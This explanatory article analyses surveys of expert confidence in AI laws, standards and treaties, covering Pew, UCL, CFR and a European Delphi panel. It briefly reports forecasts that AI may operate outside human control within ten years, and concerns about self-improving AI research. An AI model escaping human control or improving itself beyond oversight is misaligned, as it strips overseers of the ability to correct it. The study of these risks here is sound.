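# Expert confidence in laws, standards and international agreements for AI

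## What does it mean to be confident that AI can be governed?

AI governance is the rules and institutions that steer artificial intelligence: laws, technical standards, company commitments and international agreements. Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A small number of companies build these systems, which tend to change faster than the laws that cover them. Scholars of regulation call this the pacing problem.

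Researchers have asked many hundreds of specialists in AI, law, foreign policy and security what they think of laws, standards and international agreements for AI. The answers are easy to misread because "confidence" can mean several things. Confidence in governance is the belief that governments or companies will adopt a rule, that someone will enforce it, and that it will then work. This differs from wanting the rule, since many people want rules they do not expect to see adopted.

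### Four kinds of instrument

The most familiar instrument is a law enforced by a regulator. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes the European Union's AI Act as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI. Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that, since 2 August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

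A technical standard specifies in detail how to build or test a product or run a process. Standards bodies usually write them together with industry. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, from two international standards bodies, specifies how an organisation should manage the AI it develops or uses.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company is not legally required to keep. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that twelve companies published or updated frontier AI safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable.

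In an international agreement, states bind themselves to one another. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* describes it as the first legally binding international instrument on AI.

These instruments overlap. Most risk management at AI companies is still voluntary, but Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legally required. When the EU ratified the Council of Europe convention, it declared that it would apply the convention's obligations to private companies through the AI Act. Anyone who doubts that the Act will be enforced therefore has the same reason to doubt the convention within the EU.

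### Four judgements about a rule

A proposed law might require AI companies to let independent testers examine each new frontier model before release. A person can judge whether this requirement is desirable, whether a legislature will adopt it, whether a regulator will enforce it, and whether it would reduce harm if enforced. The first is a value judgement, mixed with guesses about benefits and drawbacks. The other three are predictions, which can be checked against what happens and found wrong.

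Even adoption can be hard to judge, because a treaty can be signed without being in force. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry listed 21 signatures, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The only ratification listed was the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) had announced on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Anyone who predicted in 2024 that a binding AI treaty would exist by 2026 was therefore right only if a treaty counts as binding before it enters into force.

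The AI Act shows that enforcement can begin long after a law is adopted. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, but the powers to enforce its rules for general-purpose models began more than two years later. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes how the AI Office, the Commission unit responsible for enforcing those rules, sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents. A request for information is one of the weaker enforcement measures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to back the stronger ones: model evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

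The same letter also raises a problem about the Act's effect. The Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for instance on computing power and test results. A regulator could collect every required document on time and still miss the danger the law was meant to catch.

### Why support is no measure of confidence

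A survey finding that experts favour regulation shows what they consider desirable, not what they expect to happen. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked European specialists in AI policy to rate the same statements for desirability and for probability, and called the difference the desirability-probability gap. Of those who rated the statement that robust instruments of global AI governance would exist by the end of the decade, 86% called it desirable or very desirable, and 28% called it likely or very likely.

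National security officials show a similar split. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and reported a "broad mandate for guardrails" but low confidence that institutions are prepared to deliver them. The American public seems to agree. Fathom, a non-profit that polls Americans about AI, found in 2024 that they overwhelmingly wanted guardrails but had little confidence in government or industry to supply them. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that a second survey, in autumn 2025, found no improvement in that confidence.

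Low confidence can increase support for regulation. Someone who thinks present oversight is weak has a reason to ask for more of it, so rising support may reflect falling trust in the regulators. People can also be confident in a rule they oppose. A company lawyer, for example, may fully expect a rule to arrive and the regulator to apply it strictly, yet think it a mistake.

### A worked example

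The two experts below are invented, and they want the same law on frontier AI equally strongly. Each estimates the probability that the legislature will adopt the law, that the regulator will enforce it once adopted, and that it will reduce harm once enforced. Because each later estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened, multiplying the three gives the probability that the law will be adopted, be enforced and reduce harm.

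| | Adoption | Enforcement, if adopted | Effect, if enforced | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A (invented) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Expert B (invented) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.14 |

In a survey with only one question, about the overall chance of success, A and B would both count as pessimists, a few points apart, though for opposite reasons. A expects politicians to act but doubts that their action will have much effect, while B thinks the law would work but doubts that it will ever pass.

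Suppose the legislature passes the law. Adoption is then certain for both experts, and A's overall figure rises from 0.20 to 0.25, while B's rises from 0.14 to 0.72. Suppose instead that the law is still pending, but regulators in a neighbouring field win a run of hard cases, and both experts raise their figure for enforcement to 0.9. A's overall figure rises to 0.36, but B's rises only to 0.16, because enforcement matters only if the law passes, which B thinks unlikely. The evidence that would most change one expert's confidence would barely affect the other's, and readers couldn't have inferred this from the overall figures alone.

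The calculation is simplified. It treats enforcement as all or nothing, though enforcement comes in degrees, and it omits the harm a law can reduce without enforcement, since companies sometimes comply before any regulator acts. A and B may also have different laws in mind. A diluted law is easier to pass and does less good, which would by itself produce numbers something like A's, while a strict law would produce numbers like B's. Part of their disagreement would then be about which law they mean.

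### Who counts as an expert

No register of AI experts exists, so each research team has to decide who counts as one. For its 2024 comparison of expert and public opinion, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, listed 21 conferences held in 2023 or 2024, collected the names of authors and presenters, and invited those who lived in the United States. The conferences covered technical research, business, ethics, health care, finance and government, so the people Pew calls AI experts do not necessarily build AI systems. Pew's *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence* states that the results represent only the experts who answered, because there is no definitive picture of who the experts are. Pew could weight its survey of the public to match the population, whose makeup is known, but had no such benchmark for experts.

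AI researchers know what current systems can do and what a test can detect, which helps them most in judging whether a given rule would catch the danger it targets. A career in machine learning doesn't teach them how a bill gets through committee.

Staff at AI companies can see what outsiders cannot, such as whether an employer follows its own safety framework when a release date is near. Their salaries and shares also give them a financial interest in how their employer is judged, though this does not always keep them quiet. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention an open letter that more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier companies signed in August 2026. In it, the signatories warned that development could outpace the ability to understand or control the systems.

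Lawyers are better placed to judge enforcement, because they can tell what powers a statute confers and know how long a contested case takes. Diplomats and foreign-policy specialists are better placed to judge what states will sign and ratify, but many would not claim to know the technology well. In spring 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, surveyed its members and partner institutes abroad. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that 73% of respondents rated their own knowledge of international relations or global governance at four or five on a five-point scale, while 39% rated their knowledge of technical developments in AI that highly.

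Security officials have seen from the inside how governments respond, or fail to respond, to threats. Of the 111 respondents in the national security survey, 87% had served or were serving in the US government, for a median of ten years, so their experience is mostly of US institutions.

Forecasters are unusual experts because their skill is not tied to any subject. They practise putting probabilities on dated events and then compare their predictions with what happened. Their advantage should be greatest in predicting adoption, since a treaty or statute is either in force by a given day or not. It should be weakest in predicting effect, since people may argue for years over whether a rule reduced harm. The groups overlap in practice. Two of the four people who wrote up the national security survey work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies such predictions.

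### How surveys collect these judgements

The most common format is the agreement scale, in which respondents pick one of five steps, such as from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers use the same five steps for likelihood, desirability and importance, and often add together the percentages for the top two, as Ojanen and colleagues did to get their figures of 86% and 28%. In a small panel, such percentages represent very few people. The 28% were six respondents out of 22. "Likely" is also imprecise, since one person may use it to mean a 55% chance and another 90%.

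The judgement a scale measures depends on the wording of the question. In the questionnaire for CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents rated how likely it is that by 2035 a treaty will be in force that binds its signatories on frontier AI and includes verification or enforcement beyond voluntary reporting. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Because the question combines adoption with enforcement, a respondent who ticks "unlikely" may doubt that there will be any treaty, or may expect one without these measures. The question does not cover whether the treaty would be effective.

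A slider lets people place a mark anywhere between two described extremes. CFR used one that ran from 0, where all major countries follow common rules with enforcement mechanisms, to 100, where each runs its own competing framework. A mark at 30 is a position between those extremes, not a 30% chance of anything. Brandt and Segal report the results in the opposite direction, with low scores for low coherence, so it helps to check which direction a score uses.

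In a probability forecast, respondents give the percentage chance that an event will happen by a certain date. The national security practitioners estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Their median answer was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. With a spread that wide, the median reflects few respondents' opinions. Unlike ratings on a scale, though, forecasts can be checked against what happened when the date arrives, provided the event is defined precisely enough.

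CFR also asked people how confident they were in their own estimates, on a scale from "not confident" to "extremely confident". This is a second sense of confidence, because a respondent can be extremely confident that governance will fail.

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. The traditional aim is consensus, but a Policy Delphi aims to map disagreement and the reasons for it. Ojanen and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi in 2024. They invited 203 people, of whom 29 took part, 22 in one round and 19 in the next. They used the later round to ask new questions about concrete policies instead of asking the panel to revise its earlier answers.

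Open questions let experts answer in their own words. The answers are slow to analyse and hard to count, but they are often the only way to tell an expert like A from an expert like B. One member of the Delphi panel wrote that "Regulation will not solve anything on its own" and went on to ask for competent authorities that can both enforce and advise. This expert was worried about enforcement, which a tick beside "unlikely" would not have shown.

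## Do AI researchers trust governments and companies to manage AI?

In the United States, small majorities of AI experts surveyed by Pew in 2024 did not trust the government or companies to manage AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 53% of the experts who answered had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among the American public, the figures were 62% and 59%.

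Pew found the 1,013 experts through conference programmes and surveyed them online between 14 August and 31 October 2024. It surveyed 5,410 American adults in mid-August. Both surveys ended before the presidential election that November, so most respondents presumably took "the US government" to mean the Biden administration and the Congress of the time.

The two groups differed far more about the technology than about the institutions in charge of it:

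| | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally more than harm them | 76% | 24% |
| Feel more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
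| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

Experts were 39 points more likely than the public to expect AI to be good for the country. The two groups differed much less in their confidence in those managing AI, by nine points for the government and four for companies. People can apparently expect AI to bring benefits and still doubt the people managing it.

The question about government doesn't show whether experts doubt that rules will be adopted, enforced or effective. The doubt in CFR's survey of foreign-policy experts was more specifically about speed, as only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI. The two confidence questions also differ, because one is about whether the government will be effective and the other is about whether companies will be responsible. So although 53% lacked confidence in the government and 55% in companies, this doesn't show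 that experts trust the government more.

Few of these experts seem to distrust the government because they oppose regulation. In the report's chapter *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compare the fear that the government will go too far in regulating AI with the fear that it will not go far enough. Of the experts, 56% worried more that it would not go far enough and 21% were unsure, so at most 23% worried more that it would go too far. About six in ten of the public also feared that it would not go far enough.

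These percentages do not show how many experts want more regulation but trust nobody to supply it. If 56% fear too little regulation and 53% lack confidence in the government, anywhere from 9% to 53% of the sample could hold both views. By the same arithmetic, between 8% and 53% lack confidence in both the government and companies. The overlap matters for policy because someone who distrusts only companies has good reason to want a strong regulator, while someone who distrusts only the government may prefer to leave more to the companies.

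### University experts and company experts

Trust in companies depends heavily on where an expert works. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups gave similar answers about the government. Pew had too few respondents from non-profits and government to report those groups separately.

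The overall figure for companies therefore depends on the mix of university and company researchers in the sample. The share lacking confidence would have been about 50% instead of 55% if respondents had been split evenly between the two groups, and below 50% if most had come from companies. The figure for the government would have changed little in either case, so it is the more robust finding.

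Company staff may be more trusting because they have seen safety work that outsiders never hear about. They may also be reluctant to think badly of the industry that pays them. University researchers have their own interests, since they compete with companies for staff, computing power and influence over what the field studies. Pew's figures cannot separate these explanations. The category "private companies or businesses" could cover both a bank's data scientist and an engineer at a frontier developer, so the 39% does not show what staff at frontier companies think of their own employers.

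### Reasons the experts gave

Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts at length between 18 October and 26 November 2024. That is too few to show how widespread a view is, but some of the experts explained why they had doubts.

One university expert watched congressional hearings on AI and concluded that the legislators "don't understand it at all". This expert thought regulation very important but doubted that the government could bring in enough specialists to do it well. This is a concern about regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, skill, money, information and legal powers that a public body has for making and enforcing rules. Hiring several hundred good engineers at an agency might ease this concern, but a new statute would do little.

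The doubt about companies concerned their motives. An expert who worked at a private company said that companies had "a ton of responsibility" but that it did not weigh heavily in their decisions about what to pursue and how quickly to release it. Greater expertise would not solve this problem, because a company that understands a risk may still release a product early if a rival is about to. Because of this kind of competitive pressure, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development.

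Other interviewees wanted more modest rules. An expert at a non-profit wanted regulation to be limited so that the country would not fall behind, but thought it "wild" to have no guardrails at all. Another, who worked in government, wanted companies to be transparent and to let people opt out or correct anything in a product that misrepresents them. Either could have told Pew that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, so that answer does not necessarily indicate support for licensing frontier models or halting their development.

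### Trust in particular institutions

Pew treated "the government" and "companies" as single bodies, but an earlier survey by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked about different kinds of institution separately. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports the 2019 responses of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They had high trust in international organisations and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook.

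On this evidence, researchers who distrust "companies" may distrust only some of them, and the same applies to the parts of a government. The question also differs from Pew's. Trusting an organisation to act in the public interest mainly means trusting its intentions, and an international body can have good intentions but lack the power to enforce its rules. The high ranking of international organisations is therefore weak evidence that researchers expected global rules to work. The survey also predates ChatGPT, the EU's AI Act and the safety frameworks that companies now publish, so it is better read as a record of past opinion than as a measure of opinion today.

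### What researchers want from regulators and developers

A much larger survey took place at almost the same time as Pew's. A team at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people in June and July 2024, using names from AI papers posted to a public archive since 2020, and analysed 4,260 replies. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) say they believe it is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The response rate was below 8%, and 77% of those who replied worked in universities or research organisations.

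O'Donovan and colleagues did not want forecasts, and they criticise an earlier survey for asking researchers to put probabilities on events such as human extinction. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team says the answers are useful for what they reveal about perceptions of risk, not for their predictive power. The results are therefore mainly evidence of what researchers want from regulators and companies, and only indirect evidence of what they expect to get.

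Almost all respondents agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people, and women agreed more strongly than men. Few people would reject such a statement, and respondents could agree with it without believing that regulators will consider these effects.

Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, who note that developers of a technology have often found it easy to shift responsibility onto its users. Many of the respondents build AI systems, so some of them were accepting responsibility for their own work. The statement did not specify who would hold the creators to account, such as a court, a regulator or an employer.

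More than 65% of respondents also wanted limits on AI companies' use of publicly available text and images to train their models, either a requirement for the creator's explicit permission or a right to opt out. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train on any of this material. Among academic researchers, 47% chose explicit permission, compared with 43% of those in industry, and O'Donovan and colleagues found no significant difference between the sectors.

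People in industry take a more favorable view of corporate conduct than academics do, with a 21-point gap in Pew's survey over whether companies behave responsibly. In the UCL survey, they were also more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Yet the two groups held nearly the same views on a training-data rule that would bind companies and probably cost them money. This is only one issue, and the surveys' samples differ, but it is a reason to be wary of assuming that industry researchers will oppose regulation because they trust their industry.

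The survey's results also resemble Pew's contrast between hope for the technology and doubt about its managers. Of the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey a year earlier. But the same three harms came top when each group chose from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough, since one sample was global and the other British. Bao and colleagues found a similar mixture in individuals when they surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, in work summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, roughly twice the share among the public. People with that outlook are both enthusiastic about AI and in favour of rules for it.

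### Why so few name regulation as their main worry

The UCL team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers by theme. Regulation accounted for 4.0% of them. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, accounted for 3.4%.

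The 4% may understate how many researchers worry about the way governments are handling AI, because the question allowed only one main worry, and most people name the harm itself before they name the failure to prevent it. A researcher who wrote "fake news" may have been thinking of platforms that no regulator controls, and one who wrote "job losses" may have had no faith in any government's plans for the unemployed, but both answers would be counted under the harm. The regulation category also combines opposite complaints, since it covers too little regulation, too much, and the wrong kind. One respondent in it feared "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions".

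Worries about companies were more common, though the team split them into several categories. Control of AI by a few dominant actors made up 3.9% of answers, development for profit over the public interest 3.2%, and the conduct of large technology companies 2.1%. The total is about 9%, or somewhat less if the team put some answers in more than one category. In a separate question, a majority agreed that the technology industry has too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. These answers fit Pew's finding that university experts distrust companies, as expected, since more than three quarters of the sample worked in universities or research organisations.

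### Support for slowing down

In early November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the UCL survey two years earlier, about half of the respondents thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, was inevitable. Those who did were more likely than the others to favour fast development (Tech Brew, 2025).

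The two surveys do not establish whether researchers have become more cautious. The UCL team asked whether AI should be developed "as quickly as possible", and someone can reject that idea and still be happy with the present speed. It is still plausible that concern rose, since AI systems became much more capable in those two years. Caution was not new, however. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% prioritised an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence.

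Support for a slowdown does not show whom researchers would trust to bring one about. A single company that slowed down could fall behind its rivals, so a general slowdown would need governments to impose it or companies to coordinate, and most of Pew's experts had little confidence in either governments or companies. Some researchers may want a slowdown because they share that doubt and think it may be possible to slow AI down but not to make institutions act faster. Others may think the systems are dangerous however good the regulator is.

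Some researchers doubt that anyone could write a workable rule for automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI. Field, Douglas and Krueger surveyed 25 AI researchers about it, and 14 ranked it as a serious or primary risk, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). The researchers were nevertheless sceptical that anyone could define effective red lines, meaning limits that developers must not cross. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying danger.

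A rule might bar AI from writing more than a fixed share of a company's code. An inspector could in principle check this, but a company might stay under the limit while AI made all the important discoveries, or exceed it while AI did only routine work. A rule against "dangerously fast self-improvement" would target the real danger, but the company and the inspector might never agree on whether anyone had broken it. The doubt is whether a rule would work even if a legislature adopted it and a regulator enforced it. More money or staff for the regulator would help only if they led to better measurements. Twenty-five people is a tiny sample, but this is the kind of judgement technical researchers are best qualified to make.

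### How far the findings apply now, and elsewhere

Americans' trust in government on AI seems to depend partly on who is in office. In Pew's 2024 survey, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under a Republican president, Pew found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans. Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to lack confidence in companies in 2024, at 60% and 59%.

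The experts' 53% comes from the same months of 2024, so it may be out of date for the same reason. Experts, too, may have been judging an administration as much as the United States' long-term ability to regulate. But another change of government might not restore the public's trust. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI.

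Public trust varies even more between countries. Ipsos, a polling company, found in 2025 that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 81% of Singaporeans and an average of 54% across the countries it surveyed. In the United States, experts and the public gave fairly similar answers about the government, but researchers in Singapore could be just as trusting as the public there or much more sceptical.

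There is little evidence from experts outside the West. Pew surveyed only people living in the United States. The UCL survey reached researchers in 92 countries, and 8% of those who gave a country, or about 300 people, worked in China. About 17% of respondents worked in low- and middle-income countries, most of them in China or India. But the questionnaire was in English only, and O'Donovan and colleagues report the answers for the whole sample, so the views of researchers in China and India cannot be separated from those of the American and European majority. None of the questions they report is about trust in one's own government. These surveys cannot show whether researchers in China have more confidence in the state than those in the United States, or more reason to be careful about answering.

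## Do policy specialists expect governance to keep pace with AI?

Most policy specialists do not expect governance to keep pace with AI. CFR surveyed foreign-policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026. More than 80% expected international AI governance in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than to coherent, and only 5% expected domestic institutions to have kept pace with AI by then. Two years earlier, most of a small panel of European specialists had also expected AI to outpace governments.

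CFR received 362 responses, of which 237 covered every section and 119 only the first two. More people therefore answered the questions on fragmentation, in the first section, than those on domestic institutions, in the third. Although the survey also went to partner institutes abroad, 84% of those who gave a location were in North America, 5% in Europe and 3%, or about seven people, in East Asia and the Pacific. About four in ten were 65 or older. The largest group, 28%, worked mainly on international relations or security, and 17% on AI or computer science research. Brandt and Segal present the results as expert expectations rather than as a representative sample. The responses mostly reflect the views of experienced Americans in and around foreign policy and include almost nobody from China.

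### How fragmented they expect governance to be

On the coherence scale, where 100 stands for common, enforced rules in all major countries, the median answer was 29 and the mean 32, and 52% of respondents chose a score below 30. Respondents agreed with one another but were unsure of their own estimates, showing what Brandt and Segal call "a high degree of epistemic humility."

The same respondents were split on how many actors would be able to build frontier systems in 2035. Only a few, said 46%, while 54% expected dozens, and hardly anyone chose the middle of the scale. Most people in both groups expected governance to have low coherence, even though governance might look easier with only a few developers, since fewer parties would have to agree. More than 80% of the whole sample expected low coherence, so at least 26% must have expected both low coherence and few developers. That is more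 than half of the people who foresaw few developers, and the same arithmetic gives a majority among those who foresaw dozens.

A low score does not rule out useful progress. In October 2025, Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, held a conference on AI and international politics. Henry and Shattuck report in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* that panelists there wanted governments to specify which kinds and uses of AI they meant to govern instead of attempting a policy for all AI. The panelists recommended starting with areas where interests overlap most, such as avoiding catastrophes and making systems reliable. If states took this advice, they could have several working agreements by 2035 and still be far from common rules for all major countries.

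### Two results that are easy to misread

Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, write that more than 70% of respondents say a serious AI accident is "the most likely trigger for change". But CFR listed seven possible events and asked respondents how much each would shift their estimates "if it occurred within the next three years". More than 70% answered that an accident would make governance more coherent. They did not say that an accident was likely, or that it was more likely than the other events to bring change.

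More than 70% also said that a binding international treaty or framework would make governance more coherent, which is close to true by definition. It may be more informative that up to three in ten respondents did not expect this, perhaps because they doubted that the main powers would join or comply. Respondents were more divided on protests against AI, with 44% expecting them to make governance more coherent and 35% expecting little effect.

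The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, to forecast dated events. In the survey wave described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, experts put the chance that it comes by 2035 at 50%. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035. This is only a rough guide to the accident that CFR described, which needed only "international repercussions" and could be much smaller. The forecast also doesn't cover whether the rules that followed would be good.

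The second result, the 5%, is a forecast and is not specifically about the United States. The CFR questionnaire asked how well institutions "in different countries" will have kept pace with AI by 2035. In the full results, however, Brandt and Segal write that only 5% believed domestic institutions "were keeping pace" with AI, and they set this beside a March 2026 poll in which 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. This makes the 5% sound like a judgment of the present. The article on the takeaways words it correctly.

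The scale included a middle option, "neither lagging nor keeping pace", so the result does not show that 95% expect institutions to fall behind. Respondents also had to compare institutions with AI capabilities, so someone who expected institutions to improve a great deal, and AI to improve even more, would have answered that institutions would lag.

### The United States, China and the AI companies

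CFR also asked what would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework if one emerged by 2035. More respondents chose a US-China bilateral agreement than any other option, and the European Union was another common choice. Respondents again had to assume that the event had happened, so even those who thought a binding framework almost impossible had to choose its most likely driver.

The answer therefore identifies a route to an agreement but not how likely one is. Brandt and Segal call a US-China deal "a dim prospect" given relations between the two countries, and add that it would leave out most of the world. Fifty-three percent of respondents thought that a US-China conflict would fragment governance further. CFR also asked directly how likely a binding treaty is, but Brandt and Segal's written account of the results doesn't include a figure for that question.

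If experts are right about the route to progress, it depends on two rival governments, and other states can do little to replace them. Respondents did not expect technical rules to make up for this, because they thought different markets and governments would adopt competing standards for the safety, security and transparency of frontier models.

Three quarters of respondents also expected non-state actors to gain leverage relative to states by 2035. Asked separately which non-state actors would gain the most, nearly 70% picked frontier labs and large technology firms. The other options were armed groups, criminal networks and civil society, so respondents were comparing companies with other non-state actors, not with governments. Brandt and Segal point to the Group of Seven summit of June 2026, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies joined the heads of state. More leverage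 would give companies more say over what the rules contain, but it wouldn't necessarily weaken the rules, since companies can use their influence to ask for regulation.

This is the fear of regulatory capture, in which public rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Brandt and Segal list it among the respondents' top concerns, with job losses and democratic backsliding. However, the question named only four answers, these three and courts that cannot deal with harms from AI. CFR also asked where a gap between institutions and AI would be most likely to cause instability, which assumes that there is a gap.

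The European panel had expressed a similar worry. Ojanen and colleagues asked its members to choose the three most important gaps in the EU's approach to AI from a list of ten. The most popular choice, picked by 12 of 22 experts, combined the concentration of power in the largest American AI companies with the threat of capture by industry. Some of the 12 may have been thinking mainly of market power. The two surveys are good evidence that specialists worry about capture, but neither measured how likely they think it is.

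### What European specialists expected in 2024

Ojanen and colleagues held the first round of their Policy Delphi between 16 April and 7 May 2024, shortly before the EU adopted the AI Act. This round included most of the questions about the future. Its 22 respondents were eight academics, seven people from NGOs and think tanks, five EU policymakers and two people from industry.

Of the 22 respondents, 18 (81%) thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation. The other four were neutral, and nobody thought it unlikely. Most respondents (86%) called this prospect undesirable or very undesirable.

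One policymaker said that decisions are slow in democracies because governments have to consult every group in society. Another comment was that the AI Act had taken years to draft and still struck many people as rushed. An academic on the panel called the claim that regulation lags behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true". On this view, regulation sets the values that new technologies have to meet, so a law does not fail merely because it is older than the product it covers. This objection is a good reason not to measure governance only by its speed. But even this academic must have chosen "neutral" or higher, since nobody on the panel chose a lower answer.

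The experts were much less sure about the AI Act itself. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones. Seven of 21 experts thought this approach was likely or very likely to be future-proof as general-purpose systems became more capable, five thought it unlikely or very unlikely, and nine were neutral.

Their comments show why. One think-tank expert said the original approach had not coped well with general-purpose models, but was encouraged by the final text's separate rules for them and by the Act's built-in means of amendment. The same expert added that past updates had been slow. Another thought the outcome might depend more on how European institutions performed than on the wording of the law. An industry respondent found the Act too complex and its definitions too broad, though other panel members saw that breadth as flexibility. Many of these experts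 could not give a firm answer in 2024 because they were waiting to see how the EU would apply the law. In the second round, the panel was just as undecided about whether the EU's rules would spread abroad through companies that apply one standard everywhere, which is known as the Brussels effect.

### The desirability-probability gap

The gap between what the panel wanted and what it expected was clearest for robust global governance by the end of the decade, which 86% wanted and 28% thought likely. The 28% figure makes the panel look more pessimistic than it was, because only eight of the 22 experts thought this unlikely or very unlikely, and another eight were neutral.

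Ojanen and colleagues used scales from 1 to 5, so subtracting the average for probability from the average for desirability gives a rough size for the gap. These are the six statements that the panel, on average, wanted to come true:

| Statement | Desirability | Probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust instruments of global AI governance exist by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 | 1.47 |
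| The EU sets up new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance | 4.14 | 2.82 | 1.32 |
| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems become a core part of the EU's success in AI | 3.95 | 3.09 | 0.86 |
| The EU's AI Office becomes a powerful, well-resourced enforcer within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 | 0.68 |
| Governments severely restrict larger and more capable models on safety grounds in the next few years | 3.33 | 2.68 | 0.65 |
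| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 | 0.60 |

Ojanen and colleagues conclude that experts saw the most desirable policies as the least probable, but the averages only partly support this. The panel rated global governance and citizen participation as less probable than the AI Office or the AI Act, but the least probable of the six policies was the restriction of large models, which was also the one the panel wanted least. All six probability averages are close to the middle of the scale, so the gap between desirability and probability varies mostly because the panel wanted some policies much more than others.

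Ojanen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the pacing problem and partly to the story of an AI race. If politicians believe that strict rules would mean losing the race, they will treat those rules as unrealistic, however many experts want them. The wording may also have contributed to the gap. Few people object to "robust" governance, but it is harder to achieve than weaker governance, so the adjective probably raised the first score and lowered the second. A statement about modest international rules would have produced a smaller gap among the same experts.

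The panel's views on global governance look more like those of Expert B in the worked example than those of Expert A. Its members presumably wanted international instruments because they thought these would do some good, but they doubted that states would create them.

### What has happened since

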